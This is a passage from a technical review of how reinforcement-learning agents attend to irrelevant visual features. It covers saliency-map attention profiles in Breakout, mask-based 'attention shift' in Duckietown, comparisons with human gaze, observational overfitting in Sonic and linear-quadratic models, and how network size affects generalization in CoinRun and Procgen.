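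Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can suggest a hypothesis about an agent's behavior but cannot explain it, so testing the hypothesis requires other evidence. They ran three tests on two games, which is too few to show how often the maps mislead. In Amidar, the map correctly suggested that the agent relied on the score, but the researchers could confirm this only by changing the score.

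### Attention profiles

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, accept much of this criticism and try to make maps more reliable. They add up the saliency of all the pixels that belong to each object and average the totals over a set of N frames, usually 50:

h(object) = (1/N) · Σ over frames · Σ over the object's pixels · S(pixel)

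The main version of the method first selects the neurons in the last hidden layer that account for 90% of the output's relevance, then uses relevance propagation to produce an attention profile, such as 60% on the bricks and 20% on the ball. The study recomputes this profile on the same frames throughout training, so any change must come from the network. It also compares agents under controlled conditions, runs behavioural tests, and repeats the analysis with gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring.

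The percentages reflect an object's size as well as what an agent has learned. In one check, doubling the size of the ball in Pong raised its share of attention even before training began. Comparing agents on identical frames is therefore safer than comparing a large object with a small one.

Their strongest result comes from Breakout. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms: A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts a distribution of returns. By the end of training, DQN and QR-DQN agents directed about 60% of their attention to the bricks, but A2C and PPO agents directed about 20%. The other three saliency methods also showed that DQN and QR-DQN depended heavily on the bricks, although SmoothGrad produced higher brick shares for A2C and PPO too.

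Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in reward, this time without subtracting a random player's score. For DQN and QR-DQN, the change approached −1 during training, an almost complete failure. For A2C and PPO, it stayed near 0. As a control, the experimenters recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which cover a similar number of pixels, and no algorithm's reward fell measurably. DQN agents therefore do not fail after every visual change of that size. Their fault is a dependence on the bricks' colour, which only the behavioural test exposed. A large share of attention on the bricks is not a fault in itself, because bricks are relevant in Breakout.

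Another experiment varied the size of the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which DQN and QR-DQN learn. Larger buffers raised the bricks' share of attention from about 25% to 60%. At similar scores, DQN agents with smaller buffers coped better with recoloured bricks, while the effect on QR-DQN was weaker. Each setting had only three agents, but the changes in attention again matched a difference in behaviour.

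The size of the loss may differ for other DQN agents or colours. When Blüml and colleagues turned all the bricks red, their DQN agents' score rose from 123 to 144, while i-DQN's fell from 259 to 103. The two groups trained their agents differently and used different recolourings, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

Other claims about the algorithms are based only on maps. Beylier and colleagues found that, in all four Atari games they studied, agents trained with the same algorithm had more similar profiles than agents trained with different ones. The separation between the groups ranged from 0.80 in Pong to 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The recolouring test provides evidence that one such difference in one game matters to the agents' behaviour.

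The custom Pong experiment examined how rewards affect agents' attention. One version had a single ball. Another added a second ball that earned nothing, and a third rewarded the agent for hitting the second ball and penalized it for missing. Across 50 agents per version, the profiles of the two groups with a second ball were almost completely separate (0.97 on the same scale). Agents attended more to the first ball when only that ball earned points, and more to the second when both did, although they still gave the unrewarded ball some attention.

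To connect attention with behaviour, Beylier and colleagues gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which both balls arrived at the same time, too far apart for the paddle to reach both. Agents usually went for the ball that had received more attention, and those that had trained with the unrewarded ball still sometimes chose it. These choices are direct evidence that the agents had not learned to ignore a useless object. They don't show that attention to a ball caused the choice, since the reward rules could have shaped both. The opponent in this game also follows the first ball, so an agent might locate that ball through the opponent's paddle, as in the original Pong. The researchers also trained new agents with the ball colours swapped and concluded that colour did not matter, but the check they report compares attention profiles, so that conclusion depends on the attention maps.

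In the last experiment, a PPO agent controlled a simulated arm with 26 muscles and had to press whichever of four coloured buttons matched a display. It received both visual input and proprioception, the sense of the arm's own position and movement. The profiles showed more attention to proprioception than to vision. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agent had overfitted to the fixed positions of the buttons and could reach them without vision.

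The experimenters trained ten more agents with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 cm, and these agents paid significantly more attention to the buttons than agents with fixed buttons did (p = 0.009). But they also scored far lower, averaging −4.5 against 76.4, so the comparison is between agents that had mastered their task and agents that mostly had not. When the experimenters repeated the analysis with gradients, the difference was in the same direction but the statistical test was inconclusive.

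The evidence for overfitting here comes from maps and retraining. A direct test would be to train an agent with the buttons in fixed positions and then move them. If the agent had memorized the positions, its hand should go to where the correct button used to be.

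## Where does an agent's attention go in scenes it never trained on?

The best-known answer comes from a driving experiment by Shi and colleagues. When their simulated car got stuck at an unfamiliar corner, their maps showed its attention moving from the edge of the road to the grass and a lake. They used the term "attention shift" to mean that, in a new situation, an agent's attention moves from the task-relevant parts of the scene to the background. The car failed, but it is much less certain that a shift in attention caused the failure, or even that the agent's attention had moved.

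### A network that hides most of the image

Shi and colleagues trained a second network to hide as much of the image as possible without changing what the agent does. The parts that stay visible should then be the ones the agent relies on.

The agent itself has two parts. An encoder turns the image into a compact description, and an action predictor turns that description into an action. The experimenters first trained both parts with PPO, then recorded 50,000 images together with the agent's actions. Next they froze the agent and added a decoder, which reads the encoder's description and produces a mask with a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Multiplying the image by the mask leaves a pixel unchanged where the mask is 1 and turns it black where the mask is 0. The frozen agent receives the masked image, and only the decoder learns, by minimizing this loss:

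L = Σ over images [ ½ · ‖π(m ⊙ s) − π(s)‖² + α · ‖m‖₁ ]

Here s is the image, m is its mask, ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and π(s) is the agent's action. The first term penalizes any change in the action. In Duckietown an action is two numbers, one for forward speed and one for steering. If masking changes them from 0.60 and 0.20 to 0.55 and 0.30, the first term is ½ · (0.05² + 0.10²), or about 0.006.

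The second term adds up the values in the mask, so every visible pixel adds a penalty. Without this term, the mask could show everything, since the full image reproduces the actions perfectly. The constant α sets the penalty per pixel. As Shi and colleagues raised α, the visible area shrank towards the inner sides of the lane markings and the stretches of road closest to the car.

To check that the masks keep useful information, they trained new Atari agents that could see only the pixels each method highlighted. In the racing game Enduro, these agents averaged 2,755 points with the learned masks, 1,741 with maps made by blurring and 820 with gradient maps. The learned masks therefore keep more of what a player needs, but this doesn't prove that the original agent used the same pixels, because a new agent can learn to play using pixels the original ignored.

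### One training map, ten test maps

The car learned to follow the right-hand lane on a single map, called *empty*, where it earned reward for staying close to the centre of the lane and pointing along it. Shi and colleagues then tested it without further training on ten maps, including the original, for 15 episodes each. The maps combine five routes with two settings. The suburban setting has grass and a few toy ducks, while the city setting adds water, trees, buildings, vehicles and traffic cones. The routes range from the simple left and right turns of the training map to a zigzag with several turns, an S-bend and a 180-degree turn.

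Returns fell substantially on some maps, including *S-turn-city*, *zigzag* and *zigzag-city*. The *zigzag* map has the same kind of scenery as the training map, so a difficult route can be enough to cause a large drop, even without city scenery.

Attention shift got its name from a failure in *S-turn-city* and *zigzag-city*. The car had to turn left at a corner surrounded by grassland and a lake, a situation it had not encountered in training. As it approached, the white edge line gradually faded from the mask, and the grass and the lake appeared instead. The car then got stuck. Shi and colleagues describe the shift as cumulative, presumably because a small steering error gives the car a less familiar view of the road, which further disrupts its next decision.

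### Scoring the masks

To go beyond single examples, Shi and colleagues marked the "true" features by hand in Duckietown images. They chose the right edge line and the dashed centre line, because human drivers use them and because the reward depends on the car's position in the lane. They then gave each mask two scores:

Feature overlapping rate = area of true features left visible / total area of true features

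Background elimination rate = area of background hidden / total area of background

Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels of lane markings and 18,200 pixels of background. A mask that keeps 800 of the lane-marking pixels and 1,820 of the background pixels scores 0.8 for features kept and 0.9 for background removed.

The experimenters trained several masks for the same agent, using different values of α, and averaged each mask's scores over ten images from the training map. They then let the agent drive with each mask and compared the scores with the agent's return. The table gives R², the share of the variation in return explained by a linear fit to the score.

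| Score | *Empty* (training map) | *Corner* | *U-turn* | *Zigzag* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background removed | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| True features kept | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Product of the two | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

The product works better because a useless mask can get a perfect score on either measure alone. A mask that hides nothing keeps all the features, and a mask that hides everything removes all the background, but the product is 0 in both cases. Shi and colleagues conclude that an agent performs well only if it notices the relevant features and also ignores most of the background. They call both single correlations weak, but keeping the lane markings predicts return moderately well, whereas removing the background predicts almost nothing by itself. The way the scores are combined also matters, since the F1 score, which balances how many of the true features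 a mask keeps against how much of the visible area is true features, gives an R² of only 0.02 to 0.16.

We can learn little about attention shift from these correlations. Every mask was applied to the same agent, so the comparison shows how well one fixed policy drives when different parts of its view are blacked out, not that agents with better attention cope better with new scenes. The scores also come from the training map, so they don't measure where attention goes at an unfamiliar corner. All four maps in the table are suburban, and none has a lake.

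Shi and colleagues did compare different agents in another experiment, using PPO and two off-policy algorithms, SAC and TD3. The masks for SAC and TD3 kept almost all the lane markings but also much of the background, and those agents drove less steadily and received less reward than the PPO agent. However, PPO did better on every map, including the one all three had trained on. The algorithms also differ in how they collect experience and estimate values, so attention to the background may have accompanied poor driving without causing it.

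### Did the shift cause the failure?

The main evidence that the masked regions affected the agent's driving is that it drove better without them. With the mask, the agent earned a higher average return on nine of the ten maps, all except *S-turn-city*. If the hidden regions had no influence on the agent, hiding them would not have helped.

But the return also rose on the training map. The hidden regions apparently interfered with the driving even in familiar surroundings, so the improvement is not evidence that they interfere more in new ones. A later paper from the same group, *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), reports a similar effect in unmodified Atari games. Its masks preserve the agent's value estimates as well as its actions, over whole sequences of play. PPO agents that saw only the masked screen did at least as well as with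 the full screen.

The masks are trained to leave the agent's actions unchanged, and a mask that did so perfectly would leave the return unchanged too. Since the return rose, the masked agent must have acted differently somewhere. The masks therefore cannot be a completely faithful record of what the unmasked agent was using, at least on the maps where they helped most.

The decoder, like the agent, learned only from images of the training map, so the corner beside the lake was new to both. If the lake appears in the mask, the agent may have been relying on the lake, or the decoder may have produced a poor mask because the image was unlike its training images. Sharing the agent's encoder reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the decoder still has to interpret encoder outputs that didn't occur in training. The result on *S-turn-city* fits the second explanation. If the mask wrongly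 hid the edge line at the corner, the masked agent lost a cue that the unmasked agent could still see.

Masks fail in this way elsewhere. In *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 200 levels of each of ten Procgen games and tested them on 100 others. Some agents had an extra network that learned, together with the policy, to mask irrelevant pixels. On new levels, these agents had a higher average return than otherwise similar agents in four games and a lower one in six, though many of the differences were small. In one example from Dodgeball, where the player must avoid walls, enemies and thrown balls, the agent concentrated on the area around its character in a training level. In a new level it also used other regions with no apparent meaning, which Horsch and colleagues interpret as the mask failing to generalize.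 This mask was part of the agent during training, so its errors affected the agent's decisions. A mask added after training, as in Duckietown, can make the same kind of error without changing the agent's own processing.

Two checks at the corner would help separate these explanations. The first compares the agent's actions with and without the mask in those frames. If they differ, the mask is a poor guide to that decision. The second replaces the lake and the grass with scenery from the training map while keeping the road the same. If the car then makes the turn, the background caused the failure. If it still gets stuck, it may never have learned to take such a corner.

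### Features that affect actions but not reward

The mask scores also assume that the experimenters know which features the agent needs. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in the same simulator. Three of them had also worked on the original study. They argue that a mask should preserve the agent's reward, because an agent can often take slightly different actions with the same result. For example, steering left by 0.12 or by 0.15 may avoid an oncoming car equally well. Their mask maximizes

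J = E[−D(r, r′)] − α · ‖m‖₁

where r is the reward for the agent's normal action, r′ is the reward for the action it takes when it sees the masked image, and D measures the difference between them. The formula that converts actions into reward is hidden inside the simulator, so the mask network cannot learn by following gradients back from the reward. Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train it instead.

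The mask that preserved actions highlighted the road's left white line, yellow centre line and right white line. The mask that preserved reward usually highlighted only the right white line, or the left one when no other line was in view. To find out which lines mattered, the experimenters removed them one at a time and averaged the results over 100 random seeds. The agent's return stayed about the same without the yellow line, fell slightly without the left line and fell sharply without the right line.

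The yellow line still affected how closely the masked agent's actions matched the original agent's. The match got worse when the experimenters removed the line and better when they added two more. Yang and colleagues suggest that the line helps determine the car's exact position, which matters for copying its steering precisely but not for earning reward. Including the line in the action-preserving mask therefore makes sense for predicting the agent's next move, but it is misleading about what the agent needs to drive well.

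This makes the earlier scores less reliable, because Shi and colleagues counted the centre line as a true feature. A mask could lose points for hiding the line even if the agent's driving didn't depend on it. However, the two studies used somewhat different reward rules, so their agents may have relied on different lines.

In another test, Yang and colleagues trained an agent on roads without a yellow line and found that the action-preserving mask still highlighted the line. They take this as proof that the mask shows irrelevant features, since the agent had learned to drive without the line. But a network can respond to an object that was absent from its training, which is what attention shift would involve. Removing the lines gives better evidence because it measures the effect on driving.

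The 2023 paper also reports one example of attention shift. At an unfamiliar zigzag turn, the reward-preserving mask highlighted grassland, and the agent failed. This shows that the pattern can occur with a different kind of mask, but not how common it is. As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the Duckietown experiment.

### Comparing agents with human players

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, used human eye movements as a reference instead of hand-marked features. They recorded expert Atari players who advanced the games almost frame by frame, which gave them time to look at whatever they needed. Because agents often reach situations that experts avoid, the researchers trained a network to predict where a person would look in any frame. Its predictions correlated at 0.56 with real gaze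 in games it had not trained on. The researchers then compared these predictions with saliency maps of PPO agents, made by blurring small patches of the screen.

Training made the agents' attention more like people's, though the resemblance was still modest. The average correlation with predicted human gaze rose from 0.17 in untrained networks to 0.32 in trained ones. Game scores rose along with this similarity during training, but many things improve as an agent learns, so this doesn't show that better attention produced the higher scores. The order of events in Breakout is more informative, because Beylier and colleagues found that agents began to attend more to the ball and their own paddle before their scores noticeably improved.

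The discount factor γ used in training also affected where the agents attended. Their attention was most similar to human gaze at γ = 0.9. In one Breakout example, an agent trained with γ = 0.9 attended mainly to the ball, while one trained with γ = 0.9999 attended to the number of remaining lives, which matters only much later. Agents with γ = 0.9 scored 18% higher in Ms. Pac-Man and 15% higher in Seaquest than agents with the usual γ = 0.99.

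To study new situations, Guo and colleagues took 100 frames per game from late stages that the experts had reached and the agents had not. They compared attention in these frames with attention in 100 frames from the agents' own games, using two measures. Correlation falls both when the agent overlooks something that people look at and when it attends to something that they ignore. The other measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, mainly penalizes oversights. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

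KL = Σ over pixels · Q · log(Q / P)

where Q is the human share of attention at a pixel and P is the agent's share. Suppose a person gives 80% of their attention to an enemy and 20% to a ladder. An agent that divides its attention equally between them has a divergence of 0.19. One that gives 20% to the enemy and 80% to the ladder has a divergence of 0.83.

| Game | What was new in the late frames | Similarity to human attention |
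|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | New objects, including an enemy | Fell |
| Frostbite | New objects, such as a polar bear | Fell |
| Breakout | New arrangements of bricks | Correlation fell, KL divergence barely changed |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Familiar objects, but faster and more numerous | Rose |
| Seaquest | Familiar objects, but faster and more numerous | Rose |

In one late frame of Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game with ladders, traps and enemies, the agent attended to a ladder it already knew, while people would look at a new enemy on the left. In another, it attended to a familiar skull and overlooked a burning beacon. In both frames, the agent attended to familiar objects and missed the new one, whereas in Duckietown attention seemed to drift to the scenery. In Breakout, the agents probably kept track of the ball and the paddle, which would explain the stable KL divergence,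 while the unfamiliar pattern of bricks reduced the correlation.

These results are uncertain for reasons beyond the general weaknesses of saliency maps. The PPO agents never scored a point in Montezuma's Revenge, so the largest contrast with people comes partly from a game the agents had not learned to play. The late frames came from human games and the comparison frames from the agents' games, so the two sets differed in more than novelty. The gaze network had learned from human games and may have been more accurate on the late frames, which could have raised the similarity in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest without any change in the agents. Guo and colleagues offer another explanation, that late frames contain more immediate dangers that both people and agents attend to. They call for more controlled experiments.

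They also examined the moments just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, attention was less human-like than usual, which suggests that the agent had overlooked something important. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, it was more human-like than usual. An agent can attend to the right objects and still choose the wrong action. One Ms. Pac-Man agent, for example, attended to its own character and the approaching ghost, as a person would, but ran into the ghost anyway. Both kinds of failure occurred in Breakout, where the agent sometimes didn't attend to the ball and sometimes did but missed it when it was within reach.

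Human gaze is an imperfect standard, because people also use things they remember or notice without looking at them. Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to account for this by training masks that keep the features that best predict a player's next action. They trained separate masks for people and agents in six Atari games. The human masks left less of the screen visible and matched human gaze more closely. Agents that learned to play through these masks, with 16% of the features active on average, scored about 10% higher than agents with a full view, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.238). All the frames came from the same players and games as the training data, so the study does not show how either group's attention changes in a new scene.

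The most recent evidence, from robotics, suggests instead that attention doesn't have to drift in unfamiliar scenes. *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?* (2026) compares attention maps of a pretrained robot model, AoE, on data like its training data and on tasks in unseen environments. In both, attention concentrated on the end of the robot's arm and the object it was handling, with less on the background. But the maps are illustrations without a measured rate of success or failure, and AoE may have been pretrained on far more varied data than a car that learned on one map.

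## Why does training make an agent rely on irrelevant features?

An agent's training score depends only on what happens in the training levels. If an irrelevant feature correlates with the right action in those levels, a policy that uses the feature can score as high as one that ignores it. This can lead to a failure that Song and colleagues call observational overfitting. They found a case in a video game and then built a model of the problem simple enough to solve by hand.

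### The scoreboard in *Sonic*

In the *Sonic the Hedgehog* benchmark, agents earn reward for moving to the right. Song and colleagues trained agents on 47 levels until the agents collected a reward of 5,000, then tested them on 11 others. Saliency maps highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the top left corner, clouds, and background textures, all of which are spurious features. The game plays out the same way each time, so a timer reading tends to match a particular place in the level. The background also scrolls as the character runs.

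In one of two further experiments on the scoreboard, agents saw nothing else and still reached 5,000 on the training levels. The scoreboard therefore contains enough information to do well on familiar levels, presumably because an agent can use it to learn which button to press at each moment. This doesn't prove that an agent that sees the full picture plays that way.

In the other experiment, Song and colleagues blacked out the scoreboard during training. They used two networks: NatureCNN, which has three convolutional layers, and the deeper network that the IMPALA agent uses. Average reward on the test levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with NatureCNN and from 1,130 to 1,250 with IMPALA, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. Hiding useful information would have lowered the reward, so the improvement is good evidence that the scoreboard had led the agents to learn something that didn't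 transfer.

However, the improvement was only about 10%, which left the test reward at about a quarter of 5,000. The test episodes began at various points in the levels, so the two figures aren't fully comparable, but the scoreboard can hardly explain most of such a large gap. The clouds and textures were still visible, and the new levels also had unfamiliar layouts.

### A task that changes only its appearance

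To separate appearance from layout, Song and colleagues defined a family of levels that share one task. The rules, the reward and the underlying states are the same in every level. Only the observation differs:

o = h( f(s), g_θ(s) )

Here s is the state, such as the positions of the objects in a game. The function f is the same in every level and produces everything the agent needs, such as the character, enemies and platforms. The function g_θ depends on the level number θ and produces features such as backgrounds and textures. The function h combines the two parts into one observation.

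A policy that ignores g_θ, the irrelevant part of the observation, behaves identically in every level, so its generalization gap is exactly zero. Any gap must come from the policy's use of g_θ, which makes this a much cleaner test than a new Procgen level. Because g_θ also depends on the state, it carries information about what to do in the training levels. An agent can infer the state from f, from g_θ, or from any mixture of the two.

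### Why one training level allows many perfect policies

The smallest example has a state s that is a single number, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The agent picks an action a, the next state is s + a, and the cost is half the square of the next state. The right action is −s, which brings the cost to 0. The agent sees two numbers, s and g·s, where g is a property of the level, and it uses the rule

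a = w₁·s + w₂·g·s

Its average cost is ½·(1 + w₁ + g·w₂)².

Suppose g = 1 in training, so that the second number is an exact copy of the first. Any two weights that sum to −1 then give a cost of 0. Examples are (−1, 0), which gives the copy no weight, (0, −1), which uses only the copy, and (−3, 2), which uses both numbers. Gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight in the direction that reduces the cost, ends up at one of these pairs. Because the two inputs are identical, both weights always change by the same amount. If they start at 0 and the step size is 0.1, both go to −0.1, then −0.18, then −0.244, and eventually settle at −0.5.

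In a new level with g = −1, the agent's action is −0.5·s + 0.5·s = 0, and its cost is as high as before training. The table shows how the result depends on the starting weights, the number of copies and the training levels.

| Training | Weight on s | Weight on each copy | Action in training | Action when every copy is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 1, weights start at 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −s | 0 |
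| g = 1, weights start at 0.3 and −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −s | 0.6·s |
| g = 1, nine copies, weights start at 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −s | 0.8·s |
| Both g = 1 and g = −1 | −1 | 0 | −s | −s |

Training changes both weights equally, so a chance difference between them at the start remains at the end, as the difference of 0.6 does in the second row. With d copies, the true signal gets 1/(1 + d) of the total weight. With nine copies it gets a tenth, and in the reversed level the agent pushes the state the wrong way, which brings a penalty more than three times as large as doing nothing would. A large background acts somewhat like many copies, because hundreds of pixels can carry the same information as one small object.

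Training on both levels removes the ambiguity. The weights now have to satisfy w₁ + w₂ = −1 and w₁ − w₂ = −1, and only (−1, 0) satisfies both. Gradient descent reaches that pair from any starting point.

### The linear-quadratic case

Song and colleagues studied a larger version of this example using the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control problem. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the goal is to minimize a weighted sum of squares. The policy is a matrix K that multiplies the observation. By default, the observation had 100 numbers from the invariant part and 1,000 from the part that varies by level. Every minimum of the basic control problem is a global minimum, and the gradient can be computed exactly, which removes much of the randomness of ordinary reinforcement learning.

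With a single training level, infinitely many policies are perfect, because a policy can take any fraction α of the best response from the invariant part and the remaining 1 − α from the varying part. Over the whole population of levels, only the policy that puts no weight on the varying part (α = 1) is best.

Song and colleagues calculated the weights that gradient descent reaches after training on m levels of a one-step version of the problem. If the weights start at zero and the levels' irrelevant parts are at right angles to one another, the true signal gets m/(m + 1) of the weight it should have. That is 50% after one level, 80% after four and 90% after nine. When the irrelevant part has many more dimensions than the state, the average cost in a new level is about 1/(m + 1)² of the cost of doing nothing, or 25% after one level and 1% after nine. Starting from random weights adds error,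 because training leaves some of the initial weights unchanged.

Agents need far more training levels in real games than this formula suggests. In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues found substantial overfitting with fewer than 4,000 training levels. CoinRun's levels differ in layout as well as appearance, and its agents have to learn from delayed rewards.

In experiments on the full problem, where the agent acts over many steps, the generalization gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant dimensions, so going from 1,000 to 4,000 would about double it. The example with d copies doesn't explain this pattern, because each added copy makes the irrelevant signal stronger, whereas Song and colleagues spread a signal of fixed strength over more dimensions. In their one-step formula, the error does not keep growing with the number of irrelevant dimensions. They suggest that the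 full problem's cost function, which is not convex, leads gradient descent to solutions that generalize worse.

### Features that are only usually right

In the example, the irrelevant feature matches the relevant one perfectly throughout training, but a real background is less reliable. If the match sometimes fails, the training data distinguish the two features, and an agent could in principle learn to ignore the irrelevant one. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove that ordinary linear regression does this on average when it has enough data. They also show that this no longer holds when training penalizes large weights, a common way to reduce overfitting.

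In the small example, suppose the second input has a correlation of 0.9 with s, and training minimizes the mean squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights. Even with unlimited data, the weights become −0.725 and −0.225 instead of −1 and 0. Two moderate weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight, so giving the irrelevant input some weight reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error.

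Bombari and Mondelli measure how much a model relies on an irrelevant feature by changing the rest of the image. For example, they replace a boat with an unrelated object, such as a truck, keep the blue background, and calculate how strongly the model's output still follows the original label. Reliance increases when the irrelevant feature is simple, meaning that its pixels vary together in a few consistent patterns. This fits the idea that a broad, uniform background is easy to learn from.

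Relying on such a feature can also reduce error on new data from the same source. A blue background helps identify a boat as long as most boats appear on blue water. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, for a broad class of cases, the regularization penalty that gives the lowest error on such data leaves the model partly reliant on the spurious feature. A designer who tunes an agent on levels like the training levels may therefore select for a shortcut. The theory concerns regression on fixed data, so it applies to agents only by analogy.

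### Network size and implicit regularization

Gradient descent can favour some solutions over others even without an explicit penalty, an effect called implicit regularization. This effect produced the shortcut in the two-number example. Gradient descent found the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, 0.5, among those that fit the training data perfectly, whereas the right solution has a sum of 1.

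Song and colleagues nevertheless found that implicit regularization often helps, and that larger networks can strengthen it. In the linear-quadratic problem, they replaced the policy matrix with a product of several matrices. A product of matrices is another matrix, so the extra layers did not allow any new policies. Yet the generalization gap shrank as they added layers or widened them, and the combined matrix had smaller weights. The improvement must have come from the path that training took.

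Adding layers would not fix the problem in the two-number example. When two inputs are identical and their weights start out equal, training updates those weights equally, however many layers follow. A larger network can change which solution training finds, but it cannot add information missing from the training levels.

The results were more mixed in simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole or making a jointed body swim. Each agent trained with PPO on ten levels and received 30 relevant numbers and 100 irrelevant ones. Larger networks often generalized better, but the benefit depended on the task and on the activation function, which determines how each neuron responds to its input. For example, deeper networks with tanh did better at balancing the pole but trained poorly on a running task.

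To test convolutional networks, Song and colleagues turned the state into an image, half from the invariant part and half from the varying part. IMPALA-Large generalized best, followed by IMPALA and then NatureCNN, the same order as in CoinRun. The images contained no game objects, so the ranking doesn't depend on how well the networks recognize coins or platforms.

They then removed the invariant half to test how well each network could memorize. Without it, no rule could work across levels, so an agent could succeed only by learning each level separately.

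| Network | Parameters | Levels it could memorize | Levels it could not memorize |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 600,000 | 30 | 50 |
| IMPALA | 622,000 | 2 | 5 |
| IMPALA-Large | 823,000 | – | 2 |

The largest network memorized the least, although it had the most parameters. Song and colleagues take this as support for implicit regularization through residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. NatureCNN and IMPALA have almost the same number of parameters, so they differ mainly in design. The deeper networks may also simply have been harder to train on these artificial images, which would limit memorization without any bias toward relevant features.

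### CoinRun with 100 levels

Song and colleagues also trained much larger networks, most of them designed for image recognition, on 100 CoinRun levels. Scores are rounded to the nearest half point, and a score of 10 means the agent reaches the coin every time.

| Network | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 10.0 | 6.5 |
| Inception-v4, ShakeShake | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| IMPALA-Large with batch normalization | 10.0 | 5.5 |
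| ResNet-50, ResNet-152 | 10.0 | 5.5 |
| MobileNet-v1, MobileNet-v2 | 10.0 | 5.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| NASNet-Mobile | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| NASNet-CIFAR | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| AlexNet, CifarNet | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| VGG-A, VGG-16 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Relational Memory Core | 9.0 | 2.5 |

These networks score almost the same in training, but their scores on new levels range from 2.5 to 6.5. Size alone does not explain the range. ResNet-152 has about three times as many layers as ResNet-50 but scores the same, and the MobileNets, which were designed to run on phones, also match that score.

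The lowest scores may reflect no useful generalization at all. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) found that random play scored an average of 3.3 on new levels in the Procgen version of CoinRun. Song and colleagues used the earlier version, so the comparison is approximate, but AlexNet and the VGG networks seem to have done no better than random play. Scores also depend on how an agent picks its actions. Keshari's trained agents averaged 5.7 on new CoinRun levels when they drew actions at random according to the policy's probabilities, but 3.6 when they always took the most probable action. Differences of half a point between networks are small by comparison.

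These scores do not show which features the networks used, and a network may score low because it failed to learn jumping in general. Song and colleagues also found that wider and deeper fully connected networks did better on CoinRun, but they trained those agents on unlimited levels, so there was no fixed set of backgrounds to memorize.

### Do larger networks still help?

Cobbe and colleagues saw diminishing returns in CoinRun from networks larger than IMPALA-Large. Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that larger networks still help in many cases, but that the benefit depends on where the extra parameters are.

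The standard IMPALA network turns its final feature maps into a list of numbers, each tied to a place on the screen. At the basic width, the layer that receives this list holds 84% of the network's 626,256 parameters. In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) instead averaged each feature map into a single number. They trained PPO agents on all 16 Procgen games, and their largest network scored 17% higher on unseen levels than the largest IMPALA network, with 35% fewer parameters. The biggest gains came in games where the view does not follow the character. Trumpp and colleagues suggest that averaging makes the network less sensitive to exactly where an object appears.

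A follow-up, *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026), varied the image size from 48 by 48 to 112 by 112 pixels. Almost every network scored about 0.9 out of a possible 1 on the training levels. On unseen levels, the best Impoola network scored 0.674 and the best IMPALA network 0.527. Higher resolution lengthens IMPALA's already long list and adds many parameters, but IMPALA's test scores fell at the highest resolutions. Adding another block of layers, which shortens the list, let IMPALA benefit from the sharper images.

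As image resolution increased from the lowest to the highest setting, the widest Impoola network's gap between training and test scores shrank from about 0.3 to 0.23. In Starpilot, a game of flying and shooting, gradient maps also became more concentrated on the player, enemies and projectiles. This is consistent with less reliance on the background, but the experimenters did not test this by changing the background. Sharper images also make small objects easier to see, which alone could explain the higher scores.

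Song and colleagues left open whether larger networks would help agents that learn action values, such as DQN. *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that enlarging the whole network can make Rainbow, a successor to DQN, perform worse. Its explanation is that the connection between the image layers and the rest of the network needs to be small and well structured.

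The amount and variety of data matter too. Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, trained networks of about 6 million to 300 million parameters to predict what happens next in Atari games, using about two hours of play per game. When each network learned a single game, larger networks predicted held-out data better in 12 of the 26 games and worse in 6. In two games, prediction got worse before it improved as size increased, and in the other six, size made little difference. When one network learned all 26 games, increasing its size beyond what it needed to fit the training data didn't worsen prediction in any game. The held-out data came from the same unmodified games, so these results don't show whether a larger network helps an agent when a background changes.

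Larger models can also improve under normal conditions without becoming more robust. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) compares tool-using language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy on the unmodified tasks rises with size, but in most model families the percentage of accuracy lost when rewards or transitions change stays about the same or grows. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that training and test performance both rise with model size up to a point, then level off.

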